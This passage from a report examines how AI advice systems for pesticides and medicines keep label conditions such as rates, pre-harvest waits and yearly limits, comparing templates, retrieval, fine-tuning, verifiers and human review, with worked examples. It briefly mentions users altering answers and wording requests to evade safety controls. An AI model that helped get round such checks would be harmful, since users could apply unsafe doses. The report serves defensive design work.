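FDA had approved no product under the rule as of July 28, 2026, according to its web page *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024). In mid-August, FDA's *Prescription to Nonprescription Switch List* showed two approvals for 2026, a naloxone spray for opioid overdoses and an acne gel, but no statin. Neither record covers the autumn. A consultant quoted by Hayes expected AstraZeneca to apply first. A new law requires a report before October 2027 on how many drugs FDA has approved with an additional condition for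 nonprescription use, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

There is still no evidence from use outside trials. The rosuvastatin results come from volunteers who knew researchers were studying them, and buyers who aren't being studied may answer less carefully.

### Whether language models ask

AstraZeneca's application always asks the same questions because its developers wrote them into the program, whereas a general chatbot has to detect that information about the user's situation is missing.

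OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests this among other skills, using 5,000 health conversations and scoring criteria written by 262 physicians. One of its seven themes, with 594 conversations, is context-seeking, which means recognizing that important information is missing and asking for it. The best model at the time, o3, scored 60 percent on the whole benchmark, and OpenAI identified seeking context for incomplete questions as an area with substantial room to improve. GPT-5, released three months later, raised the score on the 1,000 hardest conversations from 32 to 46 percent, but those scores cover all seven themes.

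*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests specifically whether a model can choose the right question to ask. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model must pick the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but picked correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. Models could often solve the complete version of a problem without being able to identify which fact was missing from the incomplete one.

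Models can also do worse when they get the facts one at a time. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per message. The performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39 percent. The models tended to make assumptions, attempt a full answer early, and stick to it as new facts arrived. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they did nearly as well as with the original instructions.

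Real people also leave out information. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. Three language models working directly from the scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group that used other sources such as web searches. Conversation records showed that users often gave the models only part of the scenario, which better questions could fix. Users also overlooked or misread correct suggestions, and better questions could not fix that.

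The models in all these tests are at least a year old, and current ones probably ask better questions. None of the tests used product labels, so they don't show how often a model would ask a tomato grower about earlier sprays. They suggest two precautions that take little effort whichever model the developers use. Ordinary software can choose the questions from the condition record, and the model can phrase them and interpret the replies. Once the software has all the facts, it can send them to the model in one new request instead of relying on a long conversation.

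Neither precaution helps if the system ignores the facts it has. In the Chuzhou case, the farmer had mentioned both the sesame and the drone, so another question would probably not have saved the crop.

### Wrong and changed answers

Some users will guess wrong. A gardener may estimate a plot at half its real size, and a parent may give a child's weight from months ago. Asking for something the user can read or measure, such as the registration number on the container or the length and width of the plot, can reduce these errors. Software can also reject implausible values, such as a weight of 50 kilograms for a two-year-old.

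Other users learn which answer will get them the instructions. Suppose a medicine's label tells parents to ask a doctor if the child weighs less than 11 kilograms. A parent enters 9, gets a referral, and then enters 12. The first number may have been a typing mistake, so refusing every correction would deny instructions to honest users. But accepting the new number without comment would let users bypass the label's condition by changing their answer. The system can point out the difference and ask the parent to weigh the child again. If doubt remains and a mistake could cause serious harm, the system should still refer the parent to a doctor.

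It also helps to ask questions that don't reveal which answer meets the label's condition. "How much does your child weigh?" is better than "Does your child weigh at least 11 kilograms?", which encourages the user to say yes. The system can explain the limit afterwards, when the user needs to know the reason for the decision.

For medicines, software could check some answers against records. At the 2026 meeting, the company Biograph proposed that buyers consent to a search of their own medication history, according to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy. The program would look for interacting drugs and signs of other illnesses, then allow the purchase or direct the buyer to a healthcare provider. This would catch a prescription that someone forgot or concealed. It would work less well for nonprescription medicines, and a pediatrician at the meeting called for a single profile that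 includes them. For pesticides, a farm's spray records could confirm the number of applications, and its location could confirm the state.

Even a truthful answer applies only to the person who gave it. FDA advises consumers not to take a drug sold under the new rule without completing the step themselves, even if a family member bought it. The same problem arises when one person asks an advice system for instructions and another does the spraying or takes the tablets. The system should therefore ask who will use the product, then ask the remaining questions about that person.

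An advice system also has less control than a shop. AstraZeneca's application can refuse to sell the drug, but someone who asks about a pesticide often has the container already. If the system won't say how much to apply, that person can open a new chat, give different answers or guess. When the system refuses, it should therefore at least state the condition that caused the refusal and the danger of ignoring it.

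## Writing the instruction with its conditions

Suppose the tomato grower has answered the system's questions. She has sprayed once this year, at the full rate, more than a week ago, so the condition record allows another spray today. A complete answer might read:

> Spray at most 1.5 pints per acre. Leave 25 feet unsprayed beside water. Keep people out for 24 hours unless they wear protection, and do not pick for five days. Wait at least seven days before the next spray. If you use the full rate today, you will have 1 pint per acre left for this year.

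Developers can produce this text in several ways, and some make it much easier than others for the rate to reach the grower alone. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, compared five designs for advising farmers in Ghana about pests, using 1,240 simulated cases. An answer complied only if it met every rule that applied, such as using a registered pesticide and respecting the wait before harvest. A separate score gave the average share of useful items, such as dosage, dilution and safety instructions, that the answers contained. These are the results with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model:

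| Design | Answers that met every rule | Useful items included |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 78% |
| Search for similar passages | 71% | 84% |
| Lookup in a pesticide database | 83% | 88% |
| Critique and rewriting by other AI agents | 89% | 90% |
| The full system, which reuses expert-approved answers where a case matches | 94% | 95% |

Replacing passage search with a database lookup produced the biggest gain in compliance. The ranking was the same with a smaller open model, where compliance ranged from 44 to 86 percent. A language model scored the results. In a trial against human extension officers, it missed 3 of the 19 drafts that the officers had substantially corrected, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

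### Telling the model to include the limits

The simplest design is to add a line to the prompt, such as "whenever you give a rate, also give the wait before harvest." *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested such explicit requirements, though not for pesticides. Across eight models, they reduced omissions from 0.68 to 0.54 per reply, leaving about four fifths of them, and cut the share of failed replies from 52 to 43 percent. A notice about the reader had little effect, and 50 percent of replies still failed. Developers should therefore name the conditions they want instead of telling the model that its reader is a farmer.

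Long lists of requirements are also harder for a model to follow. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave three models formatting instructions along with another task. Compliance fell by 2 to 21 percent, with the largest drop for instructions about the end of the answer. A reminder brought compliance back to between 90 and 100 percent, but it became unreliable when the researchers combined several instructions, and one model then followed all of them less than half the time. The test of combined instructions used only ten prompts per combination, and the study tested formatting instructions rather than safety conditions. The findings may still apply to the tomato answer, because it has about eight conditions to include and a wait before harvest tends to come near the end.

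More detailed prompts also improve instructions for medicines. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Supported Instructions for Medication Use* tested three prompts on 104 outpatient scenarios that followed Brazil's prescribing standard. The most developed prompt did best, with 94.3 percent of its texts fully or partly acceptable. That figure doesn't show how many texts were complete, because a partly acceptable one may lack something the patient needs.

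A prompt also can't supply a fact that the model lacks, and models seem to have less information about limits than about uses. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) measured how often texts about 574 drugs mention the facts in a medical database. Wikipedia mentioned 20 percent of the diseases the drugs treat but only 10 percent of the contraindications. FDA labels, available for 472 of the drugs, mentioned 24 percent of the diseases and 23 percent of the contraindications.

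The researchers then asked five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model multiple-choice questions from memory. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5 percent for the smallest model to 49.8 percent for the largest. Accuracy on contraindications never exceeded 27.2 percent, where guessing would give 20 percent. These are small models from 2024, and the study shows only a correlation between accuracy and text coverage. Larger models surely store more of this information, but contraindications are probably still where a model's memory is least reliable for a developer.

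### Retrieving the label

Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model text from the label, but it can supply a condition only if the retrieved passage contains it. Rayeed and colleagues tested this with three models. When the FDA label named the contraindication, the models answered correctly 55.8 percent of the time with a passage from the label, compared with 40.0 percent with a passage from Wikipedia and research abstracts. When the label didn't name it, the label passage lowered accuracy from 17.1 to 12.2 percent.

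Retrieving only the "Contraindications" section misses most of the contraindications that the label names. That section named 2.6 percent of the contraindications in the database, while the whole label named 22.9 percent. Most of those named outside the section were in sections on warnings or on particular groups of patients. Both figures are low partly because the database often lists a narrower form of a disease than the label does.

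Whether a search finds the right passage also depends on how the user words the question. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026) searched 2,882 passages from official Bangladeshi farming publications. A search by meaning put the right passage in the first ten results for 97 percent of formally worded safety questions, but for only 9 percent of questions in farmers' everyday language. The safety questions used the documents' vocabulary, including product codes, so the success rate for real farmers' questions about doses could be much lower than 97 percent.

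Developers can avoid much of this problem by identifying the product first and fetching its whole label by registration number. Current models can process dozens of pages at once, but they can still drop a condition when they summarise.

### Adding rules to retrieval

*AgroLLM*, an agricultural question-answering system, combines retrieval with rules that software can check (Ravindran, Skarga-Bandurova et al., 2026). Its concepts, cause-and-effect rules and numerical limits come from 19 textbooks. The system uses them to filter the retrieved passages and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. It then checks the draft answer against the rules, and if the draft breaks one, the model has up to three attempts to correct it.

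In one example, a model was asked how much nitrogen to apply to wheat at early tillering, when the plant starts to grow side shoots. With retrieval alone, the answer was 350 kg per hectare. This exceeded a rule's maximum of 300 kg, and the model's corrected answer was 40 to 80 kg.

The researchers tested three models on 504 questions:

| Model | Retrieval alone | Retrieval with rules |
|---|---|---|
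| Mistral 7B | 73.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 95.2% |

The gains are 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The paper reports them as 1.7 to 4.07 points, but those figures are relative increases. GPT-4o mini's gain is about eight more correct answers out of 504, which is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

The rules addressed a real weakness, since numerical violations, such as recommending 400 kg of nitrogen per hectare, made up 41 percent of the errors with retrieval alone. If that share also held for GPT-4o mini, which got 6.4 percent of the questions wrong, about 2.6 percent of its answers would have contained such a violation. Ravindran and colleagues report that rewriting corrected 78 to 86 percent of the numerical and causal inconsistencies.

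For label conditions, this kind of check has three gaps:

- **Loose limits.** An answer of 250 kg would have passed the nitrogen rule, although it is three times the top of the recommended range. The checker also tolerates deviations of about 5 percent, which a label's maximum does not.
- **Missing conditions.** The checker looks for wrong statements. If the answer leaves out the wait before harvest, there is no number to compare.
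- **Answers without a source.** If the search finds nothing suitable, the model answers from memory and indicates that its grounding is limited. For a pesticide rate, it should give no answer.

The 95.2 percent score measures textbook knowledge, so it doesn't show how often an answer keeps a label's conditions. All three models are also old. *AgroLLM* (Samuel, Skarga-Bandurova and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work, had already tested the same three and reported 93 percent for GPT-4o mini with retrieval. The rules helped the two weaker models more, so they might improve a current model's accuracy less.

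### Training the model on checked facts

The non-profit Digital Green runs Farmer.Chat, an advice service that has handled more than 1.5 million questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes Digital Green's attempt to build expert knowledge into the model, so that it doesn't need to run a search when a farmer asks a question.

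Four agricultural experts reviewed answers to farmers' questions, corrected mistakes and added details such as locally approved pesticides. The study used 11,966 of the resulting answers, all for the Indian state of Bihar. A model then broke them down, through a series of prompts, into 110,723 "golden facts", about nine per answer.

Digital Green used these facts to fine-tune several existing models, training them further on examples that each paired a question with the facts that belong in its answer. The fine-tuned model produces a list of facts, and another model turns the list into a friendly reply of 150 to 300 words. This second model is prompted to keep every number and add nothing.

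The researchers tested the first stage on 1,197 questions they had kept out of training. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the answer contained, and precision is the share of the answer's facts that matched one of the experts'.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% | 50.3% | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 51.1% | 64.9% | 52.2% |
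| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 94.2% | 84.3% |

Recall nearly doubled for the two OpenAI models, but half the facts were still missing. More training data did not always help. GPT-4o mini's recall fell to 23.6 percent, lower than with no fine-tuning, when machine-generated material brought the training set to 62,000 examples. It rose to 43.8 percent with 130,000 examples.

Singh and colleagues accept the loss of precision because they consider a missing precaution or dosage detail more dangerous than a slightly imprecise extra recommendation. That is reasonable if the extra recommendation is a harmless tip, but not if it is a wrong dose. But an unmatched fact isn't necessarily wrong. On 200 pesticide questions, the complete two-stage system contradicted the experts about three times and the untrained models about six times, which is too few cases to draw a conclusion. In a blind comparison,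 agronomists preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini's answer for 203 of 308 questions.

#### How splitting facts can separate a dose from its limits

The method has conflicting aims. A golden fact should be complete, with the dose, timing and method a farmer needs to act on it. One example gives the first dose of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, for rice as 60 kg per hectare, three weeks after transplanting. But the extraction prompt requires exactly one claim per fact, so it splits recommendations that have several parts.

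The paper's appendix shows this with another recommendation for urea. The original advice is to apply 120 kg per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, on moist soil. It becomes five facts:

1. Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare.
2. Split it into two doses.
3. Apply the first dose at 21 days.
4. Apply the second dose at 45 days.
5. Make sure the soil is moist.

If a model's answer includes only the first fact, the farmer knows to apply 120 kg but might apply it all at once. The answer would still have perfect precision, because its only fact matches one of the experts' facts.

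If a model recalled each fact with a probability of 50.3 percent, independently of the others, only 6 percent of the answers that gave the 120 kg would also contain the other four facts. The real figure should be higher, because a model probably recalls facts from the same recommendation together more often than that, but Singh and colleagues don't report it.

Splitting a recommendation into separate facts is useful for scoring because it shows exactly which details an answer lacks, but it is riskier for training. Developers could split recommendations only when they score answers. Alternatively, they could give all the parts of a recommendation a common identifier and have software remove the dose whenever another required part is missing.

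#### What the second stage adds

The second stage raised the safety score, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Second stage | Safety score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.98 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.10 |

A language model assigned these scores. Its criteria reward safety precautions, but they also reward encouraging the farmer to consult local experts and using general chemical categories instead of brand names. A reply can therefore score higher by referring the farmer to an adviser, even if it adds no conditions. Rewarding general categories even conflicts with stating label conditions, which are specific to a product.

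In the paper's full example, about an insect on rice, the second stage kept all six facts from the first, including the 14-day wait before harvest and the protective clothing. It also added advice to consult an extension officer, which was harmless but went against the instruction to add nothing. The dose was 0.5 ml of insecticide per litre of water, but none of the facts gave the amount of water per hectare, so even a perfect second stage could not have included that limit. A farmer who uses twice as much of the mixture puts twice as much insecticide on the field.

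Updating is another problem. Singh and colleagues warn that pesticide approvals and resistance change within one to three years, and a developer can't correct one entry in a trained model as easily as in a database. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. The researchers didn't compare their method with retrieval, and the models they fine-tuned are several generations old, so the study doesn't show that training is the better choice today.

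### Filling a template from the record

With a template, ordinary software writes the instruction by inserting values from the condition record into a fixed sentence. For the tomato insecticide, the template could be "Spray at most [rate] and do not pick for [pre-harvest interval]." If the second field is empty or nobody has checked it, the software produces no sentence, so the grower never sees the rate alone.

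The pest-advice system in *PestMA* (2025) instead gives the model an example case with the matching advice and instructs it to follow the pattern. A model can copy the example's layout perfectly and still leave out required content or invent it.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system Amazon Pharmacy has used to turn doctors' shorthand into directions for patients. Its design is close to a template. A small language model finds the verb, dose, route, frequency and any additional information in the prescription, and software assembles the sentence. The software stops if the frequency is missing, a tablet has no dose, a field has several values, or something conflicts with the pharmacy's drug database.

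In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, MEDIC produced directions for about 80 percent and stopped on the rest. The researchers compared it with a free-writing model they had trained on 1.5 million past directions. Over all the prescriptions, the free-writing model made 1.51 times as many errors that a pharmacist would have had to catch. But where MEDIC did produce directions, the free-writing model made only 0.58 times as many of these errors as MEDIC. MEDIC's overall advantage therefore came from stopping on the difficult cases.

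After the pharmacy began using MEDIC, the number of errors pharmacists caught in directions fell by 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 40). Technicians and pharmacists still checked the directions. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

A template protects only the fields it requires. MEDIC stops if the frequency is missing, but it treats additional information, such as what the medicine is for, as optional. Errors in this additional information were the most common type among the pharmacy's past near-misses. Developers therefore have to include a required field for every condition they ranked as required.

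Answers to follow-up questions can also bypass the template. For example, the grower might ask for the total for 12 acres and the model might answer only "18 pints". The software should fill the template again for every answer that contains an amount. It should do the same if a model translates the finished text or rewrites it to sound friendlier, because the model can drop a field.

A related design reuses whole answers that an expert has approved. The Ghanaian system did this for 59.6 percent of its cases. It required the same crop, pest and category of growth stage, then scored the similarity of the location and the description of the damage. If the remaining cases met every rule 89 percent of the time, as the critique design did, the reused answers must have done so about 97 percent of the time. But the matching doesn't account for how many times the farmer has already sprayed, so an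 answer that was right for a first spray could be unlawful for a fourth.

### Quoting the label

An advice system can also show the label's own words instead of paraphrasing them. Software should copy the text by page and line, because a model that retypes a quotation can change it. Reza and colleagues took this approach to source details. A script, not the model, inserts the publisher, document and page number, so the model can't invent a page.

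Quoting the label prevents wording errors, but the system can still leave out conditions. "Apply 1.5 pints per acre" may be an exact quotation and still omit the wait before harvest, which can be on the next line, and the distance from water, which is four pages earlier. The system has to quote every line that the condition record lists as a source. For the tomato insecticide, that means eight entries from three pages, in the label's language and with its cross-references, which would be tedious to read.

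Quotation is most useful where a paraphrase would hide a problem. If a label limits a product to 2.73 fluid ounces a year without stating the area, the system can quote the sentence, point out what is missing and direct the user to the manufacturer. Quotation also suits conditions that don't fit into a field, such as a description of soils where the product may harm the crop.

### Why "always read the label" is not a condition

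Developers can end every answer with "Always read and follow the label." This advice is correct and easy to add, but it leaves users to do the work they asked the system to do. A grower who reads "Do not pick for five days" knows how long to wait. If the answer only refers her to the label, she has to find it, suspect that it contains a limit she hasn't heard of, and locate that limit among dozens of pages before she sprays. She has little reason to start looking when the answer already seems complete.

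The same line also appears below both safe and dangerous answers, so readers can't tell from it that something is missing. In the Chuzhou case, the farmer had never noticed the small print above his chat that told users to check the output.

The best argument for the line is that someone who does read the label can catch any mistake in the answer, including those the developers never thought of, which no list of stated conditions can do. This is a reason to add the line to a complete answer, not to use it in place of a condition. In *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose, but haven't yet tested, a similar combination for pesticide questions, in which the model cites the label or another official source, reminds users to follow local rules, and never recommends an off-label dose.

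A reminder is most useful when it tells the user what to check:

- **The container may have a different label.** "Check that your label lists tomatoes and allows 1.5 pints per acre. If it differs, follow your label."
- **The system lacks a required condition.** "I can't give you a rate, because it depends on the regional map that comes with the label."
- **The answer leaves out less important conditions.** "The label also has instructions for storage and cleaning the sprayer."

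Developers can test a system's answers by deleting the general reminder and checking whether every required condition is still there. Evaluators should give no credit for the reminder alone. Otherwise, a system could improve its safety score without stating any more conditions.

### Choosing a design

A template filled from a checked record is the safest default for any answer that contains a rate or dose. The language model can still interpret the question, prompt the user for missing facts and explain the reasons for a condition. If a product has no record, the system can quote the label or refer the user to an adviser. The table's ratings cover each design on its own and are judgements based on the evidence above, because no study has compared all seven on real labels.

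| Design | Coverage | Cost | Readability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for limits | Any question | Very low | High | Omits a condition or invents its value |
| Retrieval from labels | Any product whose label is in the collection | Low | High | Misses the passage with the condition, or drops it when summarising |
| Retrieval with rules | Topics for which someone has written rules | Medium | High | Catches a wrong number but not a missing condition |
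| Training on checked facts | Topics in the training data | High at first and again at each update | High with a second stage | Recalls the dose without its limits, or recalls an outdated fact |
| Template filled from a record | Products and uses with a checked record | High at first, low per answer | Good but repetitive | Gives no answer, or repeats an error in the record |
| Reuse of approved answers | Common cases that an expert has already reviewed | Expert time for each new case | High | Applies an old answer to a case that differs in an unchecked fact |
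| Quotation from the label | Any product with a current label | Low | Low | Quotes the rate but not a limit printed elsewhere |

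## Checking the draft before the user sees it

A language model that writes freely can drop a condition, and a template can repeat a mistake in the record used to fill it. Developers can therefore hold back every draft answer until it passes a verifier, a separate check that compares the draft with the source and blocks or removes anything the source does not support.

### A model that cannot release its own answers

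Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *KrishokTech*, describe a Bengali advisory system for farmers in Bangladesh that works this way. A language model writes the answer, but fixed rules decide whether a request may go ahead and whether the farmer sees a dose. The system covers six crop groups and has five stages:

1. Software converts dialect words and Latin-script spellings into standard terms, then looks for high-risk chemicals, poisonings and personal crises. If it finds one, it ends the request and refers the farmer to a farm helpline or the emergency services. A question about applying paraquat goes to the helpline, for example.
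2. If the farmer wants a treatment but has not named a crop, the software asks for the crop before it searches for anything. It also shows some advice that involves no chemicals.
3. The software searches about 2,100 passages of official guidance and discards those that mention only other crops. If the farmer's photo clearly shows a different crop from the one in the text, the system withholds chemical advice until the farmer chooses between them.
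4. The model drafts an answer from the remaining passages.
5. The verifier compares each dose in the draft with those passages and with the range that Bangladesh's agricultural research institutes permit. If a dose fails either comparison, the verifier deletes the sentence and the system delivers the rest.

In the researchers' demonstration, the model drafted a sentence recommending a dose for potato blight that was ten times the permitted amount. The verifier deleted the sentence before the user saw the answer.

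The main tests covered each control separately:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 real questions from farmers, 30 of which named no crop | All 30 halted, the other 170 continued |
| 400 vague or colloquial queries | Queries that returned wrong-crop passages fell from 36.5% to 30.25% with the right crop supplied, and to 0 with the filter |
| 454 conflicts between photo and text, and 454 matching pairs | 453 conflicts caught, no false alarms |
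| 118 dose errors inserted into 38 correct answers | 114 removed, and none of the 38 original answers rejected |

The zero in the second row is less impressive than it looks because the filter and the test used the same list of crop names, so the filter could not fail the test. When Reza and colleagues inspected the passages for 30 queries by hand, 4 included plants missing from the list, such as carrot and sweet potato. A passage on the right crop may also cover the wrong disease. In a check of 120 queries, the search found a passage on the correct disease for only 20, with or without the filter.

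Most of the conflicts between photo and text were synthetic, but the system also caught 53 of the 54 that came from farmers' questions. Reza and colleagues tested requests worded to evade the safety rules, and the controls stopped most but not all of them.

A larger test of the verifier used 350 inserted errors and gave a less flattering result. It caught 296 of them, or 85 percent, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of error:

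| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Dose too high | 100% |
| Dose too low | 100% |
| Wrong chemical | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 73% |
| Invented pre-harvest interval | 65% |

The verifier checked the amount most reliably and the waiting period before harvest least reliably. A wrong unit can be as dangerous as a wrong number, since confusing millilitres with litres changes a dose a thousandfold.

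### Errors and omissions

Like the rule checker in AgroLLM, this verifier looks for wrong statements, so it passes a draft that gives the right rate but leaves out the wait before harvest. To find omissions, the software has to take each required condition from the condition record and look for it in the draft.

Deleting sentences can even create an omission. Suppose the label requires five days before harvest and the model drafts this:

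> Spray at most 1.5 pints per acre. Do not pick for two days.

The second sentence is wrong, so the verifier removes it. Everything left is correct, but the grower no longer learns that there is a wait. Reza and colleagues did not test how often this happens. Developers can prevent it by checking for omissions after every deletion. If a required condition is missing, the software can insert it from the record or withhold the rate as well.

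Many developers would instead give the source and the draft to a second model and have it flag problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such AI judges on notes of medical consultations. They made flawed copies of accurate notes, removing a fact from some and adding or altering content in others, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower than the original. Guessing would give 50 percent. Eight versions of the judge scored 79 to 94 percent on added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 percent on omissions.

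Telling the judge to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. One version with that instruction flagged 40 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of the flawless ones. Detection improved when the researchers had a model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Flawless notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
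| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Most omissions still got through. The eight simpler judges ran without intermediate reasoning to keep costs realistic, so a more expensive set-up might do better.

In medicine, part of the difficulty is deciding what the draft should include. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's records doctors would include in a summary. Their software takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and checks whether an AI-written summary covers them. Two doctors reviewed up to ten flagged omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had ranked the sentences. Lin and colleagues also cite a review of 147 AI-written summaries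 in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements, so a system that checks only for false statements may miss the more common problem.

Past answers would be a poor guide to which label conditions to include, because the advisers and shop assistants who gave them may have left out the same conditions. An advice system with a condition record doesn't need to rely on past answers, because its developers have already marked which conditions are required. Checking its drafts for omissions should therefore be easier than the medical check, although neither study tested this on labels.

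The check still has to match each value to its meaning. If a label requires seven days between sprays and five before harvest, a draft that swaps them would pass a simple search because it contains both numbers. One solution is to have a model sort the draft's statements into the same fields as the record, then have ordinary software compare the two.

The check also has to run on the final text. KrishokTech shortens its verified answers to fit into text messages. In a test on 100 long answers, cutting off the text kept both the dose and the chemical's name in 14, and the best method kept both in 61. The scoring program recognized a chemical in only 67 of the original answers, so 67 was apparently the highest possible score. A farmer who receives a dose without the product's name may use that dose for the wrong product.

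### A third spray that breaks the yearly limit

A draft can still contain mistakes when every sentence is correct and no condition is missing. For example, the invented tomato insecticide used earlier has a limit of 1.5 pints per acre per application, with no more than three applications and 4 pints per acre a year. It also requires at least seven days between applications and five days between the last application and harvest.

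A grower has 1,000 square feet of tomatoes. An acre is 43,560 square feet, or 43.56 times as much, and 1.5 pints is 24 fluid ounces. The most she can use in one application is therefore:

24 ÷ 43.56 = 0.55 fluid ounces

She has sprayed twice this year at the full rate, most recently eight days ago, and plans to pick in six days. The model drafts this answer:

> Use up to 0.55 fluid ounces on your 1,000 square feet. The label allows a third application, and eight days is long enough since the last one. Do not pick for five days. The yearly maximum is 4 pints per acre.

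The arithmetic is right, every statement agrees with the label, and the draft includes every limit on amount and timing. An error check and an omission check would both pass it. But the plan itself is unlawful:

| Condition | Plan | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.5 pints per acre | At most 1.5 | Pass |
| Number of applications | 3 | At most 3 | Pass |
| Interval between applications | 8 days | At least 7 | Pass |
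| Pre-harvest interval | 6 days | At least 5 | Pass |
| Yearly amount | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5 pints per acre | At most 4 | Fail |

Only the last row adds up the amounts from all three sprays. To fill it in, the software needs the amount the grower used each time as well as the number of sprays. If she had used half the rate for the first two, a third spray at the full rate would bring the total to 3 pints, and the draft would be fine.

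The software can work out the correct maximum from the record:

allowed rate = the smaller of 1.5 and (4 − amount already used this year)

After two full applications, this gives 4 − 3 = 1 pint per acre, or 0.367 fluid ounces for her plot. Software should round a maximum down, so the answer should give 0.36, not 0.37. Warning her before the first spray would be even more useful. If she wants three equal applications, she can use at most 1.33 pints per acre each time, provided the label permits that lower rate and it still controls the pest.

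Hospitals face the same problem with paracetamol (acetaminophen), because a tablet can be a correct dose by itself and still push the day's total over the limit. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* (Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues, 2020) examines software at a Swiss hospital that looked for new doses every five minutes. The software added up the doses from the last 24 hours, compared the total with the patient's weight and checked the interval between doses. Of 13,196 adults who received the drug in 2017, 2,292 got more than the daily maximum of 4 grams at least once. In 87.9 percent of cases the cause was a switch from intravenous to oral doses.

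The software flagged 34 of the 39 patients who got more than 5 grams in a day, but only 28 percent of the 2,276 who got between 4 and 5 grams. Staff could record a dose up to an hour before giving it, and the software then left that dose out of the total. An alert that doses were too close together could also hide the alerts about the total and the patient's weight. Many patients' weights were missing or out of date. An advice system should therefore run every check and report every failure, and its total should include the spray the user is about to apply or the tablet they are about to take.

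### Extension officers in Ghana

The pest-advice system Pezego-HITL (short for "human in the loop") adds a human review after an automatic audit. A farmer reports a pest through a phone app. If the system has no approved answer to a similar case, it looks up the permitted pesticides in a database and a model drafts advice. The audit then checks that the active ingredient is registered, suits the crop's growth stage and stays within the dose limits. If the draft fails, the model rewrites it. An extension officer, a public adviser to farmers, then accepts or edits the result, and the system stores the approved version for reuse.

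Li and colleagues had officers review 135 reports during training sessions. The officers accepted 116, including 14 whose wording they changed without altering the advice. They made substantial corrections to the other 19, some of which needed several kinds of change:

| Kind of correction | Reports |
|---|---|
| Pesticide choice or dose, such as adding a brand name or exact dilution | 16 |
| Safety, such as protective clothing, re-entry intervals or keeping away from water | 9 |
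| Inspecting the field or controlling pests without chemicals | 9 |

The nine safety corrections show why an audit for errors is not enough. The sample audit prompt has the model check registration, dose and regional bans, but a draft could pass all three checks and still omit how long people must wait before entering the field. Checking drafts for omissions against a record could have caught some of the nine cases without an officer.

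The compliance rate of 94 percent in the simulated cases came from software alone, so it doesn't measure what the officers added. Reusing approved answers let the system produce 95 percent of its answers within 12.9 seconds, down from 28.6, but Li and colleagues did not measure how long a farmer waits for an officer. Before they had the app, 70 percent of the officers typically took between 2 and 24 hours to give a recommendation. It is also unclear how often an officer sees a reused answer, because Li and colleagues write in one place that such answers go straight to the farmer and in another that they go to officers first.

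The workload could be heavy. The 30 officers surveyed support an average of 1,481 farmers each, though the number varies greatly. If each farmer sent one report a season and each review took five minutes, an average officer would spend 123 hours a season on reviews. Li and colleagues conclude that the system keeps the burden low because officers edited few drafts, but officers also have to read the drafts they don't edit.

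Software could be used to choose which drafts an officer reads first. The language model that scored the simulated cases flagged 18 of the 135 reports, including 16 of the 19 that needed substantial correction. (The paper gives the model's accuracy as 91.9 percent, but these counts work out to 96 percent.) Officers who read only the flagged reports would have read 87 percent fewer reports.

### Human review or automatic blocking

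Reviewers can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognize what is absent. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of other errors. Most of the missing information would still have reached the patient.

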